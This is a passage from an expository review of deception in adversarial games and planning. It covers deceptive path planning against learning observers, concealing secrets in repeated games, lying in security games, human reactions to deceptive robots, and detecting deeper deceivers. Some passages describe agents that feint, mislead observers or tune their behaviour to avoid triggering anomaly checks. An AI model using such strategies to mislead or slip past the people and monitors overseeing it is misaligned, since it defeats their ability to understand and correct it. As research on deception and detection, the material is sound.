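| Against older ambiguity planner | New planner better | New planner mostly better until step 26, then worse |
| Against conservative planner | New planner better or about equal | New planner better or about equal |

Outside the window, the older planners did better on the first map, and results were mixed on the second. Their planned routes on the first map were mostly shortest paths and so failed to deceive. On the second, they often planned detours to suggest goals that the observer could not obstruct.

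These results show that an actor can exploit a naive observer more effectively by considering what the observer will do with its beliefs, but not that the same deception would work against a strategic observer. In the gate example, a strategic observer might expect actors that want A to push p just below 0.4, and so might close A's gate anyway. The conservative planner's guarantee would still hold because it doesn't depend on beliefs. When set to favour deception over short routes, the new planner produces nearly the same routes as the conservative planner, and these may be its safest choice against an observer of unknown sophistication.

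*Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) studies a strategic version of this problem. An actor crosses a graph while an adversary makes parts of it harder to travel. Both have private information and update their beliefs from each other's actions, so the adversary can mislead the actor too.

### How strong the evidence is

Deception aimed at a naive observer is certain to fail against a strategic one only if it is predictable. If the observer knows that actors always feint, or has a copy of the planner that generates the feints, the observer can infer the real goal from the feint. Few observers know that much about the actors they watch. An observer who faces a mix of honest and deceptive actors will still fall for most feints if feints are rare.

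The main evidence on observers that play an equilibrium strategy without knowing the actor's habits comes from one paper's simulations, which have two goals and a defence that accumulates over time. In those simulations, deception does less well against such observers but does not fail outright. Exaggeration loses more than ambiguity because a detour gives the defender extra time, while an ambiguous route may be as short as an honest one. This could change if the defender had to commit its only guard early, since a feint that drew the guard away would then be worth a longer detour.

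*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* reports that older planners lose their effect, but the observer in that study learns the real goal after every encounter.

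## What repeated encounters do to deception

An observer that learns the actor's real goal after each encounter can compare the actor's behavior with that goal, so a trick that works once may not work again. But the actor can learn too, and it can plan early encounters with later ones in mind. Aumann and Maschler began studying this problem in the 1960s, using games that two players repeat many times and in which only one player knows exactly which game they are playing.

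### Using a secret gives it away

In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, Renault (2008) describes a model in which chance picks a fixed state and only one player learns it. In every round, both players act at the same time and then see each other's actions. The uninformed player may never see the payoffs, so it has to infer the state from the informed player's actions.

Suppose a smuggler's buyer is always on the same road, either the north or the south. Every night the smuggler takes one road and the police watch one. If he takes the buyer's road while the police are watching the other, he gains 1 and they lose 1. The police find out which road he took, but not whether he made a sale.

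| Buyer's road | Smuggler takes | Police watch south | Police watch north |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 1 | 0 |
| North | South | 0 | 0 |
| South | North | 0 | 0 |
| South | South | 0 | 1 |

If the buyer is equally likely to be on either road and he goes straight to him, he earns 1/2 on average on the first night, when the police can only guess. After that they know where the buyer is and he earns nothing. If he tosses a coin every night to choose his road, he earns 1/4 a night on average and the police learn nothing. Over ten nights, he earns 2.5 by tossing a coin and 0.5 by going straight to his buyer. If he knows that the tenth night is the last, he can toss a coin for nine nights and then go to his buyer, for a total of 2.75.

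Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) describe the general problem as a trade-off between the short-term gain from using information and the long-term advantage of concealing it. In games with a fixed end, the informed player often hides its secret first and uses it later, as the smuggler does. In simulations by Ghimire and colleagues (2024), the informed player concealed its target mostly when it started equally far from the possible targets.

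With the signs of the payoffs reversed, a gang waits on one of the roads instead of a buyer. It robs the smuggler of 1 if he takes that road while the police watch the other. The game is still zero-sum, so the police gain what he loses. He loses 1/4 a night on average if he ignores what he knows and tosses a coin, but nothing if he always takes the road without the gang. The police can work out where the gang is after one night, but they can't gain from knowing it.

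*Concavification* explains why the two games differ. Let p be the police's probability that the buyer is on the north road, and let u(p) be the average payoff the smuggler can guarantee himself each night if he ignores his information. An unwatched trip north is worth p on average, and an unwatched trip south is worth 1 − p. His best strategy is to go north with probability 1 − p, which earns him p(1 − p) on average whatever the police do, so u(p) = p(1 − p). In the game with the gang, the same reasoning gives u(p) = −p(1 − p).

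By letting his secret influence his choice of road, he can split the police's belief in two, as the attacker did on the harbour map. If he ignores his information from then on, his average payoff lies on the straight line between two points of the curve u. Splitting helps him only if such a line passes above the curve at p. The concavification of u is the lowest curve that is nowhere below u or any of these lines.

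With a buyer, u is a hill, and every such line lies below it. Splitting a belief of 0.5 into 0.3 and 0.7, for example, lowers the payoff from 0.25 to 0.21. With a gang, u is a valley, and the line joining its two ends is at height 0, the payoff the smuggler gets by revealing everything. Aumann and Maschler proved that the concavification is the game's long-run value.

The best strategy can also lie between these extremes. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player averages 0 whether it reveals everything or nothing. It averages 1 by choosing one of two actions at the start, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 that depend on the state, and repeating that action forever. The opponent's belief then moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there.

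An informed player can't beat the concavification for long, because each use of the secret moves the opponent's belief, which can move only a limited amount before it reaches certainty. For the smuggler with a buyer, Renault's bound on the nightly average over T nights is 1/4 + 1/√T, so the smuggler can average at most 0.35 over a hundred nights and 0.26 over ten thousand.

To calculate p after each night, the police would need to know the smuggler's strategy. They can hold him to 1/4 without knowing it, using a method that Renault credits to Blackwell and Kohlberg. In this game, they keep two tallies, one for each road, of the nights when he took that road and they were watching the other. If one tally exceeds a quarter of all nights so far, they watch that road. If both do, they choose a road at random, with probabilities proportional to the two excesses. In the long run neither tally stays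 above a quarter, so he can't average more than 1/4 wherever his buyer is, even though the police never find the buyer.

### Giving up early gains

The smuggler protects his secret by making his behaviour uninformative. An attacker can also mislead the defender about the secret, as the poachers did by imitating another type. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines when such misleading behaviour is worthwhile against a defender that expects it.

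Nguyen and colleagues study a game in which an attacker and a defender move at the same time in each of two or three rounds. The attacker's type determines how much it values each target. The defender knows how likely each type is and updates these probabilities after every attack. Nguyen and colleagues compute a perfect Bayesian equilibrium and count an attack as a lie if another target would have given the attacker a higher payoff in that round.

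Lying lowers the attacker's payoff in the current round and helps only if it changes where the defender puts its guards later, so the attacker gains nothing by lying in the last round. Suppose that attacking the second-best target in the first round lowers the attacker's payoff by 2, but misleads the defender and so raises the payoff by 1.5 in every later round. The lie then reduces the attacker's total payoff by 0.5 in a game of two rounds but increases it by 1 in a game of three.

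In randomly generated games (220 per setting in the main tests), attackers lied most when the defender was unsure of their type, since a belief close to 0 or 1 is hard to shift. They lied more when there were more targets and less when the defender had more guards, since a defender with a guard for every target protects them all whatever it believes. First-round lies were somewhat more common with three rounds than with two. In three-round games, attackers that lied in the first round tended to lie again in the second, while those that started honestly rarely switched to lying unless the defender already thought their true type unlikely.

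Nguyen and colleagues also tested a defender that updated its beliefs but assumed no attack was deceptive. Deceptive attackers gained a great deal against this defender, but most of that gain disappeared when the defender allowed for deception. However, the better defence is hard to compute. Finding the equilibrium took more than 24 minutes with three rounds and only five targets.

Most of these results are for players who move simultaneously. Nguyen and colleagues studied a game in which the defender commits first, with one guard, two targets and two attacker types. They proved that if the defender doesn't randomise among patrol plans, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies. This is a narrow case, and the proof doesn't rule out other equilibria in which the attacker lies.

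### People who have been fooled before

People notice repeated deception, even though they don't calculate equilibria. Dragan and colleagues had each participant watch six deceptive motions by a simple animated robot. Halfway through each motion, participants guessed the robot's goal, then saw where it went. The researchers excluded people who failed a control question, which left 51 participants in three groups.

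In one group, the robot always exaggerated towards the decoy, and in another it was always ambiguous. In the third group, it used the mixed strategy from the zero-sum game described earlier. It exaggerated its motion in the first round, and then was equally likely to exaggerate towards the decoy or clearly indicate the real goal.

Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round, while ambiguity fooled about 40 per cent of people. By the sixth round, exaggeration had lost much of its effect and ambiguity worked significantly better. Across all six rounds, ambiguity fooled people about half the time, which was not significantly different from exaggeration. The mixed strategy fooled people significantly more often than either.

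The mixed strategy did well because people kept trusting the robot. The robot lied in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and was truthful in rounds 3 and 5, so someone who always believed it would have been wrong four times out of six. This success was partly luck, because an initial lie followed by five fair coin tosses would fool such a person 3.5 times on average. Over a much longer series, Dragan and colleagues expect people to be right half the time, as in the game's equilibrium, so the mixed strategy would do no better than ambiguity.

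Some people may be slow to adapt because they don't recognise the deception. In a separate experiment, 12 people rated a robot arm before and after it misled them about which bottle it would pick up. Seven thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand, and three explained it by the mechanics of the arm, for example that it had to stretch out first. On average, people trusted the robot less afterwards and rated it a better adversary. One participant thought the deception was deliberate but trusted the robot no less, because it had not broken any rules.

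The sample is very small, but it suggests a problem for models in which observers adapt after being wrong. An observer who attributes a feint to clumsiness has no reason to expect another feint.

### Opponents that only count

A machine that learns from every encounter may also fail to catch up with a deceiver. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents whose behaviour depends only on how often the deceiver has taken each action. It defines the *deception bonus* as the most a deceiver can earn against such an opponent, minus what it could earn by announcing the best fixed mixed strategy and keeping to it, so randomising alone doesn't count as deception.

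One of their games works like guessing which hand holds a coin. The guesser gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets a tiny reward for passing. It always makes the choice that would have earned the most if made in every past round. The hider alternates hands, starting with the right.

| Round | Guesser | Coin is in | Hider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guesses left | Right | 1 |
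| 2 | Guesses right | Left | 1 |
| 3 | Passes | Right | 0 |
| 4 | Guesses right | Left | 1 |
| 5 | Passes | Right | 0 |

The guesser passes when the counts are level. Otherwise, it guesses the hand that has held the coin more often, and that guess is always wrong. The hider wins every second round forever, whereas the best strategy it could announce in advance, a fair coin toss, would earn nothing. The pattern is easy to spot, but this guesser misses it because it ignores the order of events.

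The bonus isn't always positive. For example, if one action is always best for the opponent, nothing the deceiver does will change the opponent's behaviour. In random games, Ahmadi and colleagues found that the average bonus was much larger when the game was zero-sum, and that it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Against the guesser's learning rule, planning a deception that gets within even a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every game unless P = NP. Ahmadi and colleagues also cite earlier work on learning rules that allow no bonus. Whether repetition helps the deceiver therefore depends a lot on how the observer learns.

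### An observer that learns from every journey

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* applies this question to routes. Its observer is a neural network that reads an actor's positions in order and gives a probability to each of five goals. The researchers first trained it on shortest paths. In each *episode*, or journey, it receives between 40 and 60 per cent of the path and predicts the goal. It then receives the complete path and the real goal, and adjusts slightly so that it would give that goal a higher probability. The actor also adjusts, using the observer's prediction.

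A planner designed for a fixed observer keeps producing similar routes, and the network learns to associate them with their goals. An actor that adjusts after every journey still lags behind the observer. Let θ(k) be the settings of the actor's route-choosing program in episode k, and φ(k) those of the observer. The actor changes θ(k) to θ(k+1) to do better against φ(k), but in the next episode it faces φ(k+1), which the observer has already updated using the path the actor just took. Each correction therefore targets the observer's previous settings, and the paper argues that this lag builds up.

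The proposed method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), adds a slower kind of learning. After every M episodes, it also changes the settings from which the actor starts its next series of adjustments. The aim is to find a starting point θ(0) that minimises

L(θ(M), φ(M))

where L is the actor's loss after both sides have adjusted M times. The loss is lower when the actor reaches its goal cheaply, when the observer gives the real goal a low probability, and when its probabilities are spread evenly over all five goals.

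Changing θ(0) affects this loss by changing both the settings the actor ends up with and the paths from which the observer learns. An actor that accounts for its effect on the observer's learning could choose paths that make the observer easier to fool in later encounters. This is what the paper means by anticipating the observer's learning.

The tested program probably does not anticipate the observer's learning. The theoretical analysis includes the effect on that learning, but the update formula does not. To save computation, the program also omits the second-order terms the analysis relies on. The paper's mathematical demonstration of anticipation is for M = 1, but in its experiments DeMP with M = 1 did about as well as an actor without the slower learning. The benefit appeared only with larger values of M, and intermediate values worked best. It may come from learning at two speeds rather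 than from predicting the observer.

The main tests used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with large obstacles. Each run lasted 400 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times with M set to 2. They compared DeMP with an honest actor, Liu and colleagues' ambiguity planner, a later variant of that planner called DEAM, and a reactive actor that used DeMP's learning system but adjusted only after each episode.

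DeMP kept the probability of the real goal lowest throughout. The ambiguity planner began well because the observer had seen only efficient routes, but it and the other comparison actors became steadily less deceptive. By the last episode, the observer recognised their goals early in the journey. DeMP's routes became more varied over time and were slightly longer. The paper presents these results as graphs and does not quantify DeMP's lead.

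In a further test, a pirate chased the actor across a 49-by-49 grid with many random obstacles, always heading for the goal that the observer thought most likely. The researchers used actors and observers taken from the earlier experiment after 50, 200 and 400 episodes, with 100 trials for each combination. The pirate caught every kind of actor more often as the observer gained experience. It caught DeMP least often, and its capture rate rose most slowly against DeMP.

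The paper is inconsistent about whether the real goal changes between episodes. In one passage, the goal is chosen at random for each episode, while in another it is chosen once at the start of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same for 400 episodes, an observer told the real goal after each episode could just repeat it as the next prediction, and the experiment would mainly show how slowly this network learns. If the goal changed each time, the observer would have to learn how the actor's routes relate to its goals, which is a fairer test of deception.

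In either case, the observer learns only from past journeys. It doesn't account for the actor's intent to mislead it, or for the actor changing routes in response to its last prediction. An observer that did could train on the routes it expects the actor to try next. DeMP relies on the observer's predictions after each attempt to adjust, so the observer could also report false ones or withhold them, as the assassin in the convoy story probably would.

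The experiments also don't include an observer that plays an equilibrium strategy. If the goal is drawn afresh for each journey, such an observer keeps its guarantee without learning the actor's habits, and since its strategy is fixed, the actor has no learning to anticipate. Even an observer that ignored the route and picked one of the five goals at random would be right a fifth of the time against any deceiver.

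## What the observer must know and the cost of needless suspicion

An observer that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't have to learn the actor's habits, but it needs a correct model of the game. Researchers disagree about how much it can safely assume. An observer falls for feints if it expects too little deception, but expecting too much makes it guard the wrong place when an actor is going where it seems to be going.

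### What recognition models take for granted

Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, identify 20 assumptions that goal recognition research makes, often without stating them. Unless a paper says otherwise, the actor has one goal and keeps it, and it either doesn't know about the observer or doesn't react to it. The observer and the actor share the same model of the world, including the cost of each action. Even stated assumptions can be unclear. "Equal priors" may mean that the goals stay equally probable throughout or only that they start that way, and a "rational" actor may never take an unnecessary step or may merely prefer lower-cost plans.

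Strategic observers drop the assumption that the actor ignores them, but most need other knowledge instead.

| Observer | Probability of each goal or type | Costs and payoffs | What the actor knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modulating recognizer | Assumed equal | Cost of each route | Not needed |
| Ang and colleagues' defender | Needed | Its own payoffs | Not needed for the guarantee |
| Defender that follows the progress rule | Only which of two goals is likelier | Distances | Not needed for the guarantee |
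| Eater that guards against the worst case | Not needed | Distances | Not needed |
| Ranger with a policy for poachers | Needed | Both sides' payoffs | Poacher knows the policy and keeps up its act |
| Observer that models the actor's reasoning | Needed | Both sides' payoffs | How deeply the actor reasons |

All of them need a complete list of candidate goals and assume that the goal stays the same. Masters and Vered found only one group of researchers whose model explicitly allowed for changing goals. A passenger who turns round after hearing of a gate change makes the same moves as one who feints, so an observer that expects deception but still assumes fixed goals will mistake honest changes of mind for feints.

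### The price of a guarantee

Suppose an observer has to place its only guard after the actor's first move. The actor wants one of two possible goals, and either goes straight to it or feints by starting towards the other. The table gives the chance that the guard reaches the real goal in time.

| Guard's position | Actor goes straight | Actor feints |
|---|---|---|
| At the apparent goal | 1.00 | 0 |
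| Nearer the apparent goal | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Halfway between the goals | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nearer the other goal | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| At the other goal | 0 | 1.00 |

Standing halfway guarantees the observer a success rate of 0.75. No other strategy guarantees more, because an actor that tosses a coin to decide whether to feint limits the observer to at most 0.75 from any position. But if all actors go straight, an observer standing halfway misses a quarter of the successes it could have had.

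Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, offer a compromise called a *restricted Nash response*. The observer starts with a model of how the actor behaves, then solves a game in which the actor must follow that model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

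In this example, the model is of an actor that goes straight to its goal. An actor that is free to choose feints if the guard favours the apparent goal. The guard's average success is then p if it stands at the apparent goal, 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) if it stands nearer to that goal than to the other, and 0.75 if it stands halfway. The guard should therefore stand halfway if p is below 5/8, nearer to the apparent goal if p is between 5/8 and 5/6, and at the apparent goal if p is higher.

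Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response does as well against the model as any strategy with the same limit on its worst-case loss. The position nearer the apparent goal has a worst-case success rate of 0.50. An observer could get the same worst case by standing halfway two thirds of the time and at the apparent goal the rest of the time, but its success rate against an actor that goes straight would be 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the nearer position.

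They tested these ideas on two-player Texas Hold'em poker. First they watched seven poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each one. The table shows winnings per hand in thousandths of a small bet. A player that always folds loses 750 per hand.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
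| Fitted to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −129 |
| Fitted to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 36 | 93 | 56 |

A60 is a weak program, yet it beat every fitted strategy except the one designed for it. The equilibrium strategy lost to none of the seven programs but won far less than the strategy fitted to each opponent. Restricted Nash responses won slightly less against the modelled opponent but greatly reduced the worst-case loss. The guard game shows the same pattern. Moving from the apparent goal to the next position lowers the guard's payoff by 0.10 against an actor that goes straight, but raises the worst case from 0 to 0.50.

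*Safe opponent exploitation* is stricter. Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. In a single round of the guard game, only the halfway position guarantees that value, so the observer can't exploit an actor that always goes straight.

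The observer has more freedom in repeated games, and Ganzfried and Sandholm worked out in 2015 which departures from equilibrium are safe there. Suppose the actor dawdles in two rounds, which raises the halfway guard's chance of success to 0.95. The observer is now 0.40 ahead of what it could guarantee. It can stand nearer the apparent goal in the next round, because doing so risks at most 0.25. Going straight every time is not a mistake of this kind, because it doesn't raise the halfway guard's chance of success.

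Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, consider equilibrium strategies too conservative against opponents of limited rationality. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, agrees that these strategies waste what a player could learn from past encounters, but finds that opponent-modelling methods have had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

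Deception makes learning riskier. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that deceptive opponents can take advantage of players who try to exploit them. In the guard game, an actor could go straight twenty times while the stakes are low, then feint when the stakes are high. An observer that had raised p above 5/6 by then would fail completely, but one that had moved no further than the position nearer the apparent goal would still succeed half the time.

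The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory because nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for very large games. Even a player that doesn't try to exploit its opponent may therefore be exploitable, so Ge and colleagues argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict.

### Guessing how far the actor thinks ahead

Some observers try to work out what the actor expects them to do. In the simplest version, a *level-k* player assumes its opponent reasons exactly one level less deeply. For example, a level-0 actor might go straight to its goal, and a level-0 observer might guard the apparent goal.

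| Level | Actor | Observer guards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes straight | Apparent goal |
| 1 | Feints | Apparent goal |
| 2 | Feints | Other goal |
| 3 | Goes straight | Other goal |
| 4 | Goes straight | Apparent goal |

The pattern repeats every four levels. A level-2 observer catches every level-1 actor but sends its guard to the wrong goal whenever an actor is honest.

In the *cognitive hierarchy* model (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), a player instead expects a mixture of all lower levels. The weight of level h is proportional to τ^h / h!, where τ is the average depth of reasoning in the population. Experiments suggest that τ is about 1.5 for people. A level-2 observer then gives level-0 actors a weight of 1 and level-1 actors a weight of 1.5, so it expects 40 per cent of actors to go straight and 60 per cent to feint. Its best position is halfway, where its average success is 0.75, compared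 with 0.74 at the position nearer the other goal.

One argument for equilibrium is that the halfway guard has a success rate of 0.75 against actors of every level, while an observer with a fixed level-k rule fails completely against some of them. But real actors reason only to a limited depth, and an observer that knows this depth can do better. If 80 per cent of actors feinted, standing nearer the other goal would raise the observer's success rate to 0.82, but it would need evidence of how deeply they reason. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of cyber defence, places a human defender at level 1 and an attacking bot at level 0, and describes this ordering as a modelling assumption.

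### Noticing a deeper deceiver

An observer that models only actors with shallow recursive reasoning has no hypothesis that fits an actor who reasons more deeply. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) show in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* that the observer can still notice that the actor's behaviour is anomalous.

In their main game, a sender divides one unit of money with a receiver in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver rejects an offer, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks that the sender either makes random offers or wants to keep as much as it can, without thinking about the receiver's beliefs. It rejects low offers from a selfish sender to raise later offers, but accepts anything from a random sender, since rejection wouldn't change the next offer.

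A deeper sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which a selfish sender would be unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is making offers at random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and Bayes' rule doesn't correct the receiver's mistake because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

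Alon and colleagues give the receiver two checks for each type of sender it knows about. The first simulates many sequences of offers from that type, compresses them with gzip, and tests whether the real sequence compresses about as well. Too many repeated offers make a supposedly random sequence compress too well. The second tests whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range expected from that type. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver rejects all further offers, which hurts both players.

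The simulated deceiver knows how the checks work. It still pretends to be random, but to avoid triggering the checks it has to vary its offers and pay the receiver more. With one choice of settings, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent.

These checks need a series of actions to examine, so they would do little against an actor's first efficient feint towards a decoy.

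Alon and colleagues also test a zero-sum game in which one player knows which of two payoff tables applies and the other has to infer it. The informed player misleads a shallow opponent by acting as if the other table applied, which can earn it 4 in a round. An opponent that reasons one level deeper recognises the deception and takes 2 a round from the deceiver, who dismisses the opponent's unexpected moves as random slips. With the behaviour check, the deceiver realises it doesn't understand its opponent and switches to a defensive strategy, and both players get 0.

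The alarm raises the informed player's payoff by 2 a round, but the player would do better still with an equilibrium strategy. If it is common knowledge that this player has seen the table, it can guarantee itself an average of 1 a round by partially revealing its secret, as in one of Renault's examples. It doesn't need to estimate how deeply the opponent reasons.

### When honest actors look suspicious

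Strict checks also raise false alarms. When Alon and colleagues' receiver met a sender whose offers really were random, strict settings often led it to reject profitable offers for the rest of the game. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with using no checks. No single setting worked best against every sender. The checks can also flag a partner for being unexpectedly generous, and once the receiver has ruled out a type, it never reconsiders.

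How much suspicion is justified depends on the penalty for a false accusation. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) describes a game with such a penalty. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. If the receiver accepts a report of k, the sender gets k points and the receiver gets 10 − k. If the receiver challenges a lie, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the receiver challenges a true report, both score as if it had been accepted, except that the receiver loses 5 points.

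The players' aim was to win by as many points as possible. Catching a lie improves the receiver's lead by 2k compared with accepting it, and a false accusation reduces the lead by 5. The receiver should therefore challenge only if

probability of a lie > 5 / (5 + 2k)

For a report of seven red marbles, the threshold is 26 per cent. For a report of two, it is 56 per cent.

In the first experiment, 212 students alternated between the two roles for 100 rounds against a computer that they thought was another person. The table shows the average lie, adjusted to a true draw of five red marbles, and the report that receivers were most likely to accept.

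| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, sender earns from red | Most accepted report, sender earns from red | Most accepted report, sender earns from blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Senders adjusted their lies to what was plausible, and receivers considered both plausibility and the sender's motive. But receivers' suspicion also hurt honest senders. When half the marbles in the box were red, the most likely draw had five red marbles. Yet when senders earned from red marbles, receivers were more suspicious of a report of five than of one close to 3.6.

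In a second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver could see only some of the marbles in the box, and the sender knew which ones. The senders' lies depended much more on what the receiver could see than on what was really in the box. Oey and colleagues conclude that people reason to at least level 2 in this game, but the data do not show how much further they go or whether everyone reasons this way.

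The security games described earlier include no honest travellers, so their defenders face no penalty for false suspicion. In Masters, Gallagher and colleagues' study of suspicious behaviour, people flagged about 87 per cent of the evasive agents and 23 per cent of the harmless ones. If those rates held in an airport where one passenger in a hundred was a deceiver, fewer than 4 per cent of the people flagged would be deceivers. Stopping everyone flagged would then be worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a deceiver was at least 26 times the harm of stopping an honest passenger.
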